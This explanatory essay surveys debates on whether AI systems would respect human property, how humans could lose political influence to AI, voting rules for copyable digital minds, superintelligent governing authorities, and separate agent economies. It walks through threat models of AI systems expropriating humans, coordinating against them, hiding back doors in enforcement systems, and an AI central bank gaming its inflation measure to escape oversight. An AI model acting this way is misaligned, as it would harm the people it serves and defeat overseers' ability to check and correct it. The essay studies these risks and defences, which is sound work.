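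The model omits several things that would protect humans further. If seizing human wealth destroyed 1 percent of all wealth, through fighting or because owners stopped investing, AI systems would gain nothing from taking a 1 percent share, even if they saw no risk in it. Risk aversion also lowers the thresholds. If four times as much money were worth only twice as much to an AI system, it would refuse to take a 20 percent share from humans at any risk above about 11 percent, or a 1 percent share at any risk above 0.5 percent.

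The calculation also leaves out factors that make robbery more attractive. The chance p should include only the danger that robbing humans adds. If an AI system expects stronger successors to rob it eventually whatever it does to humans, sparing humans makes it little safer. The strongest systems might also take more than their proportional share while facing less danger than the rest.

The model also compares a world in which all AI systems rob humans with one in which none does, but each system makes its own choice. If a system believes that the others will rob humans anyway, it will suffer the damage to property law whether or not it joins, so it may as well take its share. AI systems could therefore rob humans even when all of them would have preferred that nobody started. They could also hold back when robbing humans would have benefited them, because none trusted the others enough to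 begin.

### Other places to draw the line

The focal point protects humans only if AI systems don't find a different one that suits them better. Assadi considers three alternatives: property for a single dominant system, for the best coordinators, or for AI systems only.

Assadi accepts that property rights would be useless if one system could defeat everybody and then build whatever it needed by itself, because other owners' fear would no longer matter. He thinks this scenario is unlikely because AI abilities are so uneven. When he wrote, the best models could summarise a 50,000-word book in ten seconds but struggled to book a flight. He expects a long period in which AI systems and humans work together and AI systems accumulate property under human law. By the time human labour was obsolete, the systems would be stuck with the rules they had inherited.

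AI systems might instead recognise property only among those that can coordinate at a superhuman level. Assadi replies that even perfectly rational parties find it hard to make deals, because they hide their true strength and cannot bind their future selves. It might not help much for AI systems to show each other their code, since neural networks are opaque even to themselves. Two AI systems could build a third, a "treaty bot", to enforce their agreement, but one of them might hide a back door in it.

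He adds that unequal skill rarely leads to robbery under shared law. A man who sells ice cream on a beach could not understand Amazon's corporate structure, yet Amazon doesn't take his cart. But the ice cream seller is safe partly because courts and police that Amazon doesn't control would take his side. AI systems that did all the work might also run the courts and the police, which could weaken that protection.

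Finally, AI systems might protect AI property and ignore human property. Assadi points out that most natural ways to divide the world have never led to war, and he sees no special reason why AI systems would unite against humans instead of forming mixed alliances. Being denied rights would give them one. Slave revolts have often led to indiscriminate killing of free people, as when the Haitian ruler Dessalines ordered the deaths of the French in Haiti in 1804. Giving AI systems property would remove that shared grievance.

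This is a good argument against permanently treating all AI systems as property, but the law would still distinguish them from humans under shared rights. Salib and Goldstein would attach special duties to those rights. Each duty might be sensible, but together they would require courts to decide who counts as an AI system, and anyone who later wanted to take humans' property could use the same definition.

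### The hen and the city of mice

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the whole approach. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that AI systems could consistently respect each other's property while ignoring humans'. Two AI systems can agree on what each of them owns without agreeing that humans own most of the Earth. Similarly, someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen doesn't consider him a thief and refuse to do business with him.

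They also doubt that AI systems would need precedents to judge each other. Assadi assumes that an AI system must predict others' behavior from their past behavior. If AI systems could inspect each other's minds, they could check whether a partner was honest. If that proved too hard, they could redesign themselves to be easier to read, or jointly build a new system that represented both their interests. Humans would be shut out of such deals because they could not tell a trustworthy design from a deceptive one.

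Nobody knows whether such inspection is possible. If it is, it would greatly weaken Assadi's argument by bringing the chance p in the model close to zero. But it would have to be very reliable. Where humans own 1 percent of all wealth, each AI system would need to be more than 99 percent sure that robbing them would not later hurt it. It would need to be this sure even about later systems, which don't exist yet and no one can inspect.

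Yudkowsky and Soares then describe a city whose founding law gives mice most of the property and lets them make the big decisions by running over a board marked with the options. The law requires humans to obey. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that humans would end up with nearly all the real power, even though nobody could say exactly when the mice would lose it or what government would follow. They think a world where humans own nearly everything and AI systems do the thinking would be unstable in the same way.

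Assadi partly agrees. He told Filan that AI systems will probably come to control most property whatever humans do, because they will earn more and invest it. So the disagreement is about whether humans would keep a small share. The mouse city is less useful for that question because its mice both govern and own most of the wealth, which is when robbery is most profitable in the model. A city where mice owned one small park might last longer, but the most likely reason would be that some humans liked mice.

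### Who would be next?

The hen comparison works because farmers don't worry that their neighbours will one day treat them like hens. In the AXRP interview, Filan and Assadi discuss whether any AI system would worry about being treated as humans are. Assadi imagines a future with three kinds of AI system, from weak A systems to strong C systems, with humans weaker than all of them. He thinks the A systems would see humans robbed and conclude that they might be robbed too.

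Filan answers that the A systems still do useful work, so the strong systems could cut out everyone who produces nothing and keep everyone who produces something. In the most important step of his argument, Assadi replies that AI progress would presumably continue, so the A systems would one day be obsolete too. They would then own property but produce nothing, like the humans, so they would be foolish to help establish a rule that such owners lose everything.

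This answer works if the C systems rob whoever is no longer useful, but not if they rob whoever is not an AI system, because an obsolete AI system would then be safe. Both rules would have the same first victims, so an A system that feared being next would have to guess which one the C systems were following. Its fear would be reasonable if AI systems differed greatly from one another and some worked closely with humans. It would be less so if they were near-copies of one model, trained by one company, that thought of themselves as a single group.

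Filan also proposes a harder case, in which the strongest AI systems make up 60 percent of the workforce and never become obsolete. Assadi thinks they might still hold back from seizing property, because weaker systems could strike or demand higher pay once property looked unsafe. Filan points out that the strong systems could kill the weak ones and run copies of themselves on the captured machines, which human conquerors can't do. Assadi replies that computers are easier to destroy than land, so the weak systems could threaten to wreck their own hardware. Simple, repetitive jobs might also always suit small systems, in which case the strong systems would have to replace the ones they had killed. Neither claims to know how hard it will be to protect computers, and much of the argument depends on that.

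They then discuss whether humans treat animals as Assadi's theory predicts. Assadi thinks humans don't trade with ants because ants can't understand an offer, whereas humans could understand offers from AI systems. Filan replies that a pig has some grasp of not wanting to be killed, and humans eat pigs anyway. By Assadi's logic, people who expect powerful AI should spare animals to set a good example, yet Filan is fairly sure that most people who work on AI risk are not vegetarians. Assadi answers that animals don't spare others in return, and that most humans have never imagined being in the weaker position, while AI systems will know that stronger ones are coming. The second answer is weaker than the first, because the people Filan mentions have thought hard about stronger successors and, by his estimate, most of them still eat meat.

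A few AI systems might also break the rules even if most had good reason to keep them. Filan suggests that each system might have a 0.5 percent chance of trying to take something from humans, and that others would hold back less once one had succeeded. If 200 systems each had that chance independently, the probability that at least one would try would be about 63 percent. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning and hopes that AI systems would police each other to protect the property system. He accepts that some peoples have been expropriated, including the Tasmanians and the Cherokee, but thinks that total expropriation is rare and usually irrational.

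### Taxes instead of theft

The question of precedent hardly arises in one argument from an online forum. If eight trillion AI systems did all the work, they could vote to raise taxes on land and other property until humans could no longer afford to keep any, without breaking a law or treating humans as a separate class. A defender of property rights replied in the same discussion that the other AI systems could then do the same to those that had voted for the taxes.

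Suppose a government taxes every hectare of land at $10,000 a year. A company run by AI systems earns $1 million a year from the hectare under its data centre and can easily pay. A retired woman grows $2,000 worth of food a year on hers, uses up her savings paying the tax, and then sells. She gets a poor price because any buyer will offer less to account for the future tax. The tax is the same for everyone, but it pushes out only owners who earn little from their land.

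The reply has some force, because an AI system that expected to become obsolete should fear this tax too. But the fear would be milder than the fear of confiscation. A tax can rise slowly, owners still receive something when they sell, and investors in productive businesses have no reason to panic. The model's lost output and its chance p would both be smaller. Human governments already tax property heavily without causing anything like the Russian collapse. Shared property law could therefore work as Assadi hopes and still leave humans with little, unless a constitution limited taxes or humans kept some say over them.

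### How fast will AI systems improve?

Assadi's answer to the problem of a single dominant system depends on a forecast. He uses a model from *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), in which AI systems improve their own software. The result depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If AI systems do all the research and r is above 1, doubling the effort makes the same chips more than twice as productive, so the next round of research goes faster and progress explodes. If r is below 1, each round goes more slowly than the one before.

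Assadi thought, on weak evidence, that r was about as likely as not to have been above 1 in recent years. But companies were also adding chips and data during those years. In a software explosion, they would not have time to build many more chips, and AI systems would have to produce their own data. He notes that AI systems could discover new facts about chess that way, but not about geography. He therefore put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 5 to 10 percent. In the AXRP interview, he gave roughly the same range for the risk of human extinction or enslavement if AI systems have property rights, and thought the risk might be twice as high without them. Much of the remaining risk comes from a sudden explosion, so anyone who thinks an explosion is more likely than he does would have reason to raise both figures.

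*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) estimated how close AI development is to an acceleration that would continue without more researchers or chips. It measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. By its calculation, progress sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's engineers had reported that AI made them four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained about 16 points. That is 9 percent a point, compounded, which is well below the threshold.

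The economists think fourfold is probably an overestimate. But 9 percent is the average return since early 2025, and they believe the return has been rising. Two of them had already called an earlier version of the calculation "very loose" in a July note published by METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Sceptics had a strong case at that point. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam (2026), *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, as arguing that AI could automate only short pieces of research and that there was no sign yet of faster progress. In November, METR reported on an 11-week study of Anthropic. According to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, METR found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since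 October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. It also found that AI could not yet make very large contributions to the main stages of training on its own.

These numbers warrant caution. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the report, removed the evidence METR found most useful, and was about to sell shares to the public. METR also relied on Anthropic's internal measure of ability. And because Anthropic's computing power kept growing, the result does not show what would happen with a fixed supply of chips, the case Assadi's estimate covers. The result does weaken Naam's claim that progress had not sped up, at least for one leading company.

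According to *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. The post's own forecast is less certain, and puts the chance that AI systems fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half. Such forecasts have been wrong before, but 5 to 10 percent now looks low for an event that informed people consider a serious possibility for next year.

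A faster pace would not necessarily defeat Assadi's argument. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely at first in tasks that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. A system that wrote superb software but depended on others to run power stations and mines would still have reason to protect its suppliers' property. But Cunningham and colleagues also warn that small gaps in skill between companies could become large gaps in power. If that happened across the whole range of abilities, the leading company's systems might not need suppliers.

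How quickly AI systems arrive would also affect how clear the line between them and humans is. If many generations arrived over decades and worked in mixed companies, both sides would have time to build up property under the same law. A sudden arrival would put a small group of similar and very powerful systems opposite everyone else, which is the situation Grace feared. Assadi wants rights only for systems with lasting goals, and told Filan that giving rights to Claude 4.5 Opus, then one of the strongest models, would not make sense. The years of shared ownership that are supposed to protect humans have therefore not begun, and if the shorter forecasts are right, there may be very few of them.

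## Would humans keep political influence in institutions shared with AI systems?

Humans would need some influence over the government to stop the land tax that drives out the retired woman. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose that influence even if no AI system breaks a law or plans to seize power.

They think large institutions serve people fairly well because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because institutions depend on people. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. An institution that ruined the people it depends on would eventually collapse, which limits how badly it can treat them. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. If AI systems could do the same work better, institutions could neglect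 human interests and keep running.

### The economy

Workers have received about 60 percent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply a customer with coffee because they earn money from it, and she can pay because she earns money from her own job. If AI systems did her job and everyone else's, businesses would have less reason to produce what she wants.

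A manager who preferred human staff would struggle to keep them. AI systems work around the clock, and a company can copy a good one for the price of the computers it runs on, without paying social security contributions or a minimum wage. Expectations could speed up the shift to AI. If students expect AI systems to do accounting, fewer of them train as accountants, and firms that can't find accountants buy AI systems instead.

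Automation might look encouraging at first. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise while AI systems take over some tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. People might still live on shares or government payments, and even grow richer, while having less and less say in what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues warn that ownership may not be enough to preserve people's influence, citing the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

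### Culture

Beliefs and customs spread from person to person. Some, like recipes, spread because they help people, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. A belief that destroyed every community that adopted it would disappear with them. But AI systems could write, recommend and repeat material to each other, so a harmful belief could outlast the people it harmed.

Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example of a character that spread partly because AI systems could easily reproduce it. In 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot found that it sometimes turned into a moody and hostile character called Sydney. They posted their conversations online, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies, though Sydney did little harm.

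Humans could lose influence even if human culture did not decline. Many Indigenous artists in North America have better tools and larger audiences than their ancestors had, yet their cultures have little influence in the countries where they live. Human culture could end up in a similar position.

### The state

Governments need citizens' taxes, and they need soldiers and police officers who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Historically, this need gave them a reason to provide schools and extend the vote. If AI systems produced most of the wealth and staffed the security forces, a government could ignore its citizens much more easily. It could also spot and stop a protest before it grew.

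The nearest existing case is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its people. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and their citizens tend to take less part in politics. One exception is Norway, which was already a democracy when companies found oil there in 1969 and still is. This suggests that strong institutions can survive sudden wealth. But Norway still needs its people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and a state that did not would be a much harder test of whether such institutions can last.

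### Why one institution might not correct another

If the economy stopped serving people, a healthy state could tax AI companies and share out the money, for example by paying every citizen $30,000 a year. Citizens who angered the government would then risk losing their income, while the government, which today relies on their work and taxes, would have less to lose by angering them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the policy repairs the economy by making people depend on the state.

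Other corrections have similar side effects. A state that protected people from manipulative AI content would gain power over what they read. Giving voters more direct control over the state would leave it more exposed to whatever was manipulating the voters. Institutions can also spread harm to each other. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to influence both laws and public attitudes.

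Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the loss of human influence, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AI systems may own, and taxing the revenue they generate. They expect most such limits to be temporary, because a country that gave up the economic benefits of AI could fall behind others. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the loss of human influence. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, welcomes their argument and does not know of a good solution either.

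### Would people fight back?

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out most of politics. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, so people move towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička points out that people act on what they expect. If enough customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, workers who expect AI systems to replace them might organise, strike or elect a government that bans the systems, long before most of them have lost their jobs. He also cites the historian Roland's view that a new technology makes changes possible but people decide whether to make them.

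This makes a smooth decline less likely, but Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause a sudden social upheaval, perhaps before the technology arrives.

Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the public and the government, and that protest would weaken as the state came to need the protesters less. The dispute is therefore largely about timing. Lorry drivers can bring a country to a halt by striking only while lorries need drivers. Jedlička's objection is strongest if people react early, but the period of rising wages in the model is a reason to fear that they won't.

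Retired people have political influence without working, which gives some hope that other humans could too. Politicians court retired people because there are many of them and officials respect election results. Voting might protect humans in the same way if they kept the vote and remained a clear majority of voters, but AI systems could outnumber them if allowed to vote.

### The copying problem

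Hanson conceded that newcomers might vote away the law that protects their hosts. This danger would be greater with AI systems because they can copy themselves. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss the problem in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), which considers AI systems whose interests matter morally, as a person's do. If every such mind is allowed to vote and reproduce freely, democratic principles would entitle a huge digital majority to control the government, including welfare payments and property law.

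Suppose a country has 10 million human voters and gives the vote to 1 million AI systems, whose number doubles every month.

| Time | Human voters | AI voters | AI share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 million | 1 million | 9% |
| After 1 month | 10 million | 2 million | 17% |
| After 2 months | 10 million | 4 million | 29% |
| After 3 months | 10 million | 8 million | 44% |
| After 4 months | 10 million | 16 million | 62% |
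| After 5 months | 10 million | 32 million | 76% |

AI systems gain a majority about ten days into the fourth month. By the end of the fifth, they have more than the two-thirds that many constitutions require for an amendment. Starting with only 10,000 AI voters would delay the majority by less than seven months. The supply of computer chips would matter more, since every copy needs hardware to run on. If chips limited the AI population to doubling once a year, humans would keep their majority for more than three years.

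AI voters could decide elections well before they became a majority. If humans split 5.2 million to 4.8 million, just over 400,000 AI voters could reverse the result by all backing the losing side. Copies of one system would be more likely than 400,000 humans to vote together.

Welfare payments would have the same problem. A government with $300 billion to share could pay 10 million humans $30,000 each. After five months it would have 42 million recipients and could pay each about $7,100. A human might not survive on that, but an AI system with low running costs could cover its expenses and make more copies. Paying according to need would not help, because the energy that supports one human for a month might support ten digital minds for a year, as Shulman and Bostrom point out.

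### Ways to change the vote

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. They judge whether a rule is fair by asking if humans would accept it if they could reproduce in the same way. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely limit how many they made. Permits for copying, or a deposit to cover each copy's needs, could pass this test.

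Such limits would be hard to enforce because someone could make copies on a private computer. Bostrom and Shulman think society would need to monitor any hardware that could run a digital mind. To protect privacy, an AI inspector could examine a computer, report whether it found a crime, and then delete its memory of everything else.

The other approach is to change how votes are counted. The table compares the main ways to do this four months into the example, when there are 16 million AI systems.

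| Rule | AI systems' political power | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 62% of votes | Whoever makes the most copies wins |
| No vote | None | AI systems may have a fair claim to representation |
| Fixed quota of a fifth of seats | 20% of seats | AI members may hold the balance of power |
| One vote per lineage of copies | 9% of votes | Someone must decide what counts as a lineage |
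| Separate chambers with vetoes | Control of one chamber | Either side can block laws the other needs |

Denying AI systems the vote is the simplest rule, and it is compatible with giving them economic rights. But Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used arguments like those for this rule to justify oppressing human groups. Ziesche (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, writes that excluded groups have eventually overthrown the regimes that excluded them. The rule also does not limit the other routes to influence, besides voting, that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

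If AI systems had a fixed quota of seats, making more copies would not increase their total power. However, in a parliament of 100 seats with 20 reserved for AI systems, two human parties might win 45 and 35. Neither would have a majority, so the AI members would choose the government. A quota would also not determine which AI systems filled the seats. If each AI system had one vote, whoever owned the most copies could win all 20.

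Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who made copies of themselves might have to share one vote with them. If an AI system made 15 copies, each of the 16 would have a sixteenth of a vote. A million AI systems that started with one vote each would never have more than a million votes between them, however many copies they made. Deciding where a lineage starts is hard. If everything descended from one trained model counts as a single lineage, millions of AI systems with very different experiences might share one vote. But if a slightly altered model counts as a new lineage, a company could produce new voters by altering models.

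In *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion of democracy among copyable minds, contributors considered a waiting period before copies could vote, to deal with copies that become different over time. Children already wait years to vote, and by then many disagree with their parents. Another contributor replied that people could design copies not to change. One commenter would divide votes between human parents and their children, which would be consistent but punish parents for having families.

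Separate chambers would handle growing numbers of AI systems better than the other voting rules. Humans would elect one chamber, AI systems the other, and a law would need the approval of both. The United States Senate protects small states similarly by giving each state two senators regardless of population, and the Constitution forbids amendments that would take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without its consent. But a veto only stops new laws. If AI systems were buying up farmland, humans might need a law to limit this, and the AI chamber could block it. The arrangement would also write a line between humans and AI systems into the constitution, and Grace feared that this line would show the stronger side whom to rob.

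Shulman and Bostrom consider changing the voters instead of the rules. Developers could create a large majority of digital minds that were happy and wanted to preserve humans' privileges. Designing minds to hold particular views raises an ethical problem, since many people would object to genetically engineering children to agree with their parents. The plan would fail if the values of AI systems drifted over many generations, which Assadi thinks is possible.

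### When AI systems govern

Humans could keep every vote and still hand decisions to AI systems. Legislators might start by asking for advice, then adopt drafts they had not fully read. Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, examines the most demanding version of this problem in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026). He imagines a single AI system, far more capable than any human institution, with authority over one area, such as checking whether countries obey a treaty. Human governments control everything else, can suspend or replace the system, and must regularly renew its authority. He also assumes that the system sincerely tries to do its job.

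Rost applies six tests to this arrangement, after trying each on an institution that already exists.

| Test | Question | Existing case | Result for the AI authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can it justify its power to the people it governs? | Software that scores criminals' risk | Fails, needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can overseers demand reasons and impose penalties? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
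| Corrigibility | Can humans correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively challenge its power? | European Commission | Fails, needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government can't? | European Union law-making | Fails, better design might help |
| Resilience | Can government keep working if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, better design might help |

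The authority fails the resilience test because everything in its area depends on one system. Several AI systems that checked each other could reduce this problem. The authority also fails the subsidiarity test because its success would encourage governments to give it more work, and a crisis could push it beyond its mandate. Every handover might be lawful, as in the drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Rost thinks clear limits and an independent body to enforce them might help.

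Existing limits on shared institutions are weaker than they look. In the European Union, for example, the Commission must review a proposed law if enough national parliaments object, but it may then go ahead anyway. In 2012, twelve parliaments objected to a proposal on the right to strike and other collective action. The Commission withdrew it, but said it did so because the proposal lacked support among national governments.

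The failures on legitimacy and non-domination are more fundamental. Many political philosophers hold that a government should be able to justify its power with reasons its citizens can understand. Rost separates reasoning that someone has hidden from reasoning that humans could not follow even if they saw all of it. In 2016, Wisconsin's highest court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, although its developer kept its workings secret. The court required warnings about the program's limits and did not let it determine sentences. Publishing the code would have ended the secrecy, but publishing an AI system's code would not help if its reasoning were beyond human understanding.

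Under the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of non-domination, a person is unfree if somebody else could interfere in her life at will, even if they never do, as with a slave who has a kind master. If an AI authority were far more capable than its overseers, humans might have a legal right to overrule it but no practical way to do so. Changing the rules would not remove that gap in ability.

Critics could say that Rost guaranteed this result by taking his tests from democratic theory and then imagining a ruler nobody can understand. He replies that the tests are not rigged, because they give mixed results for existing institutions. Those results show that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that a superintelligent authority could ever pass the legitimacy test.

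### Does governing require similar minds?

Rost believes that the usual theories of government assume rough cognitive parity between those who govern and those who are governed. Central banks are a good test of this assumption, because few citizens could explain how they set interest rates. In many countries, elected politicians give the central bank an inflation target. Anyone can see prices rise, legislators can question the bank's officials with help from their own economists, and governments can eventually replace its leaders.

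Citizens therefore need some independent way to judge the central bankers' results and someone able to act on that judgment, but they don't need to match the bankers' expertise. These conditions might hold for a superintelligent central bank if its only job were to keep inflation near 2 percent. Rost's best answer is that the bank could learn to manipulate the measure, perhaps by holding down the prices in the official index while others rose. Human statisticians could guard against this by secretly changing which prices they checked, but only while they could keep those changes secret from the bank.

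Courts are harder because no one can measure whether a judge decided correctly. People accept judgments partly because judges publish their reasons, lawyers can criticise those reasons, and higher courts can overturn the decisions. Most citizens never read a 200-page judgment, but they can hire someone who understands it. If humans could not follow an AI judge's reasoning, they would lose this check, and a second AI judge could restore it only if people had grounds to trust the second one.

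Rost's premise is therefore too strong if it means that citizens must be as clever as their governors, but more convincing if it means that somebody independent must be able to check the governors' decisions. Checking an answer can take less skill than finding it. For example, engineers might be able to test a flood defence designed by an AI system even if no engineer would have invented it. But many political choices, such as how much to spend on the elderly, have no answer to check. Rost suggests limiting an AI authority to areas where people can judge its results.

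### AI delegates

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest AI delegates as a possible remedy. These would argue for people's interests and keep pace with opposing AI systems. For example, if a town published a 400-page budget that only lobbyists had time to read, a resident's delegate could find the paragraph that cuts her bus route, explain it to her and file her objection before the deadline.

Shareholder voting has a similar gap. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Demir, Hines-Pierce and colleagues, 2025) notes that people who invest through mutual funds have little control over how the funds vote. A few asset managers cast the votes with limited knowledge of what the investors want. An AI representative that asked each investor about her views could vote more as she would, even on hundreds of resolutions she would never read.

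AI advisers might also improve political decisions. Ziesche argues that human politicians are prone to bias and short-term thinking, citing the slow response to climate change. He hopes more rational AI systems could help, but warns that they might cooperate at first and turn against humans later. Kolt expects humans and AI systems to reshape the law together, and hopes this will strengthen human agency.

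Whether AI delegates that vote on citizens' behalf would strengthen representation depends on who controls them. If one company supplied them to most citizens, a small change to its model could shift millions of votes in the same direction. Delegates might also change the opinions they were supposed to represent, since citizens would know only what their delegates had told them about an issue. Letting citizens choose between competing suppliers would help, as would regularly comparing delegates' votes with what people decide when they study an issue themselves.

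Even a perfectly faithful AI delegate would only help its owner argue for her interests, without making the government depend on her taxes or labour. Delegates would therefore be most useful while governments still depend on their citizens, who could use them to negotiate protections such as a limit on land taxes or a guaranteed share of AI companies' profits. Those protections would last only if human officials, or AI systems built to uphold a constitution, still had the power and the motive to enforce them.

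## How would a separate economy for AI systems work?

The AI delegate that objects to a cut bus route could also book its owner's holiday or sell her old bicycle, and it would often deal with another person's agent. If enough agents traded like this, they would form an economy that ran much faster than the human one. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, considers how closely the two economies should connect. It calls a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents deal with one another a "sandbox economy". In computing, a sandbox is a walled-off space where a program can run without damaging anything outside.

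A company or government might set up such an economy on purpose, or it might grow without a plan as people start using agents. Its boundary with the human economy might be more or less open. The researchers call this openness permeability, meaning how much events in either economy can affect the other. For example, the boundary is permeable if a price collapse among agents can lead a bank to refuse a baker a loan.

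| | Closed boundary | Open boundary |
|---|---|---|
| **By design** | Researchers give a few agents play money to bid for turns at solving a problem | A company's staff let agents sell their real belongings to colleagues |
| **By accident** | Agents in a simulated world start trading although nobody told them to | Millions of shopping and booking agents deal with each other and with ordinary businesses |

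*Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes a Harvard experiment that fits the top left cell. Between 10 and 17 agents bid virtual money for the chance to work on a task. Helpful agents earned more, and the system could remove those that kept losing money. On a set of maths problems, one group's accuracy rose from 15.9 to 57 percent, while a single agent built on the same model scored 51.9 percent.

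Examples of a separate AI economy that arose without planning are hard to find. In the experiments in *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents needed energy to keep running, and they exchanged resources and negotiated without economic instructions. But researchers had built the world the agents traded in, so only the trading was unplanned.

### Why an open economy is the default

Tomašev and colleagues expect that, unless someone changes course, AI agents will form an unplanned economy that is open to the human one. Nobody has to decide to create it. One company releases an agent that books flights, another releases one that orders printer ink, and common technical standards let the two deal with each other. Customers prefer an agent that can pay any business, so companies have a reason to remove barriers. If such an economy is completely open, it is not really separate, because AI agents are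 simply taking part in the human economy.

Keeping the two economies separate takes cooperation among marketplaces. Suppose ten online marketplaces would each lose $10 million a year by keeping AI agents' trades apart from everyone else's. Each one that did so would reduce the expected cost of crashes by $30 million a year, with the savings shared equally among all ten. If all ten separated the trades, each would lose $10 million and gain $30 million. A marketplace that did so alone would lose $10 million and gain $3 million, so it would do better to stay open whatever the others did. These invented figures make separation look more effective than it may be in practice, because one open marketplace might be enough to let a crisis through.

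A separate AI economy could also become partly closed by accident, for example if agents had trouble paying humans. But few companies would leave that problem unsolved for long if their customers wanted agents that could pay humans.

### The parts of a partly closed economy

AI agents could use dollars, but Tomašev and colleagues think giving them a separate currency is worth exploring. Agents could trade rapidly in these credits, and a collapse in the credits' value would not directly affect anyone's dollars. Agents would still need to exchange credits for ordinary money to pay a human or a traditional business, and regulators could control that exchange. Without limits on exchange, a separate currency would offer little protection, because holders who panicked about credits would rush to trade them for dollars.

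A new currency would also let its designers give everyone equal buying power, which each person's agent would use to bid for shared goods such as computing power. The idea of equal buying power comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who proposed dividing resources fairly through an auction in which all bidders start with the same amount to spend.

Suppose Ana and Ben have 100 credits each and want the last available hour on a powerful computer. The hour is worth 60 credits to Ana and 40 to Ben, so her agent wins it for 41. Ben keeps his 100 credits and would not swap with Ana, because the hour and her remaining 59 credits are worth only 99 to him. The result passes Dworkin's envy test, which requires that nobody prefer another person's goods and leftover money to their own.

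The auction would lose this fairness if Ana could buy 10,000 more credits with dollars, so the system must restrict money coming into the separate economy as well as money going out. A cleverer agent could also bid better with the same 100 credits, and people without agents could not bid at all.

Agents also need a way to decide whom to trust. A verifiable credential is a digital certificate that its issuer signs cryptographically, so a buyer can detect tampering. A marketplace might certify that a seller's agent has completed 500 sales, and a buyer's agent could check the certificate before paying. If a scheme gives credits to every person, the credential might have to prove that the agent represents a unique human, so that one person cannot claim a thousand shares by running a thousand agents.

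Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, add that every agent should have a verified legal owner before it may enter the market. Money and markets would then be separate, but human law would still hold a person or company responsible. But Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that few legal systems make people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor control, and that an owner who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" cannot foresee much of what it will do. They discuss legal personhood for the agent as an alternative.

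### Following one rent payment

In this example, an AI agent that runs a company's delivery robots rents a garage from a human landlord for $1,500 a month. The agent holds credits worth a dollar each, but the landlord wants to be paid in dollars. The barriers below follow the DeepMind proposals, but the amounts are invented.

| Barrier | What happens | What it stops | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
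| Agent's identity | The exchange checks that a registered company owns the agent | Fraudsters with thousands of fake agents | Registration, and no access for agents without owners |
| Landlord's credential | The agent checks a signed proof that she owns the garage | Fake listings that trick agents into paying | She must obtain the proof before she can let to an agent |
| Exchange limit and fee | The agent converts 1,500 credits, within its daily limit of 5,000, for a 0.5% fee | A sudden rush out of credits | $7.50, and delays for larger payments |
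| Human review | A person approves the first payment to a new landlord | Payments by a faulty or hijacked agent | Ten minutes of work, and perhaps a night's wait |
| Emergency halt | The exchange stops all payments if trading becomes unstable | A panic that spreads within seconds | Late rent, even though neither side did anything wrong |

The landlord never holds credits, so a fall in their price cannot reduce her savings, but she can still lose her tenant. If credits fell to 50 cents, the agent would need 3,000 of them for the same rent, and a company that earned most of its income in credits might stop paying. She would then lose rent because of the crash, even though every barrier had worked.

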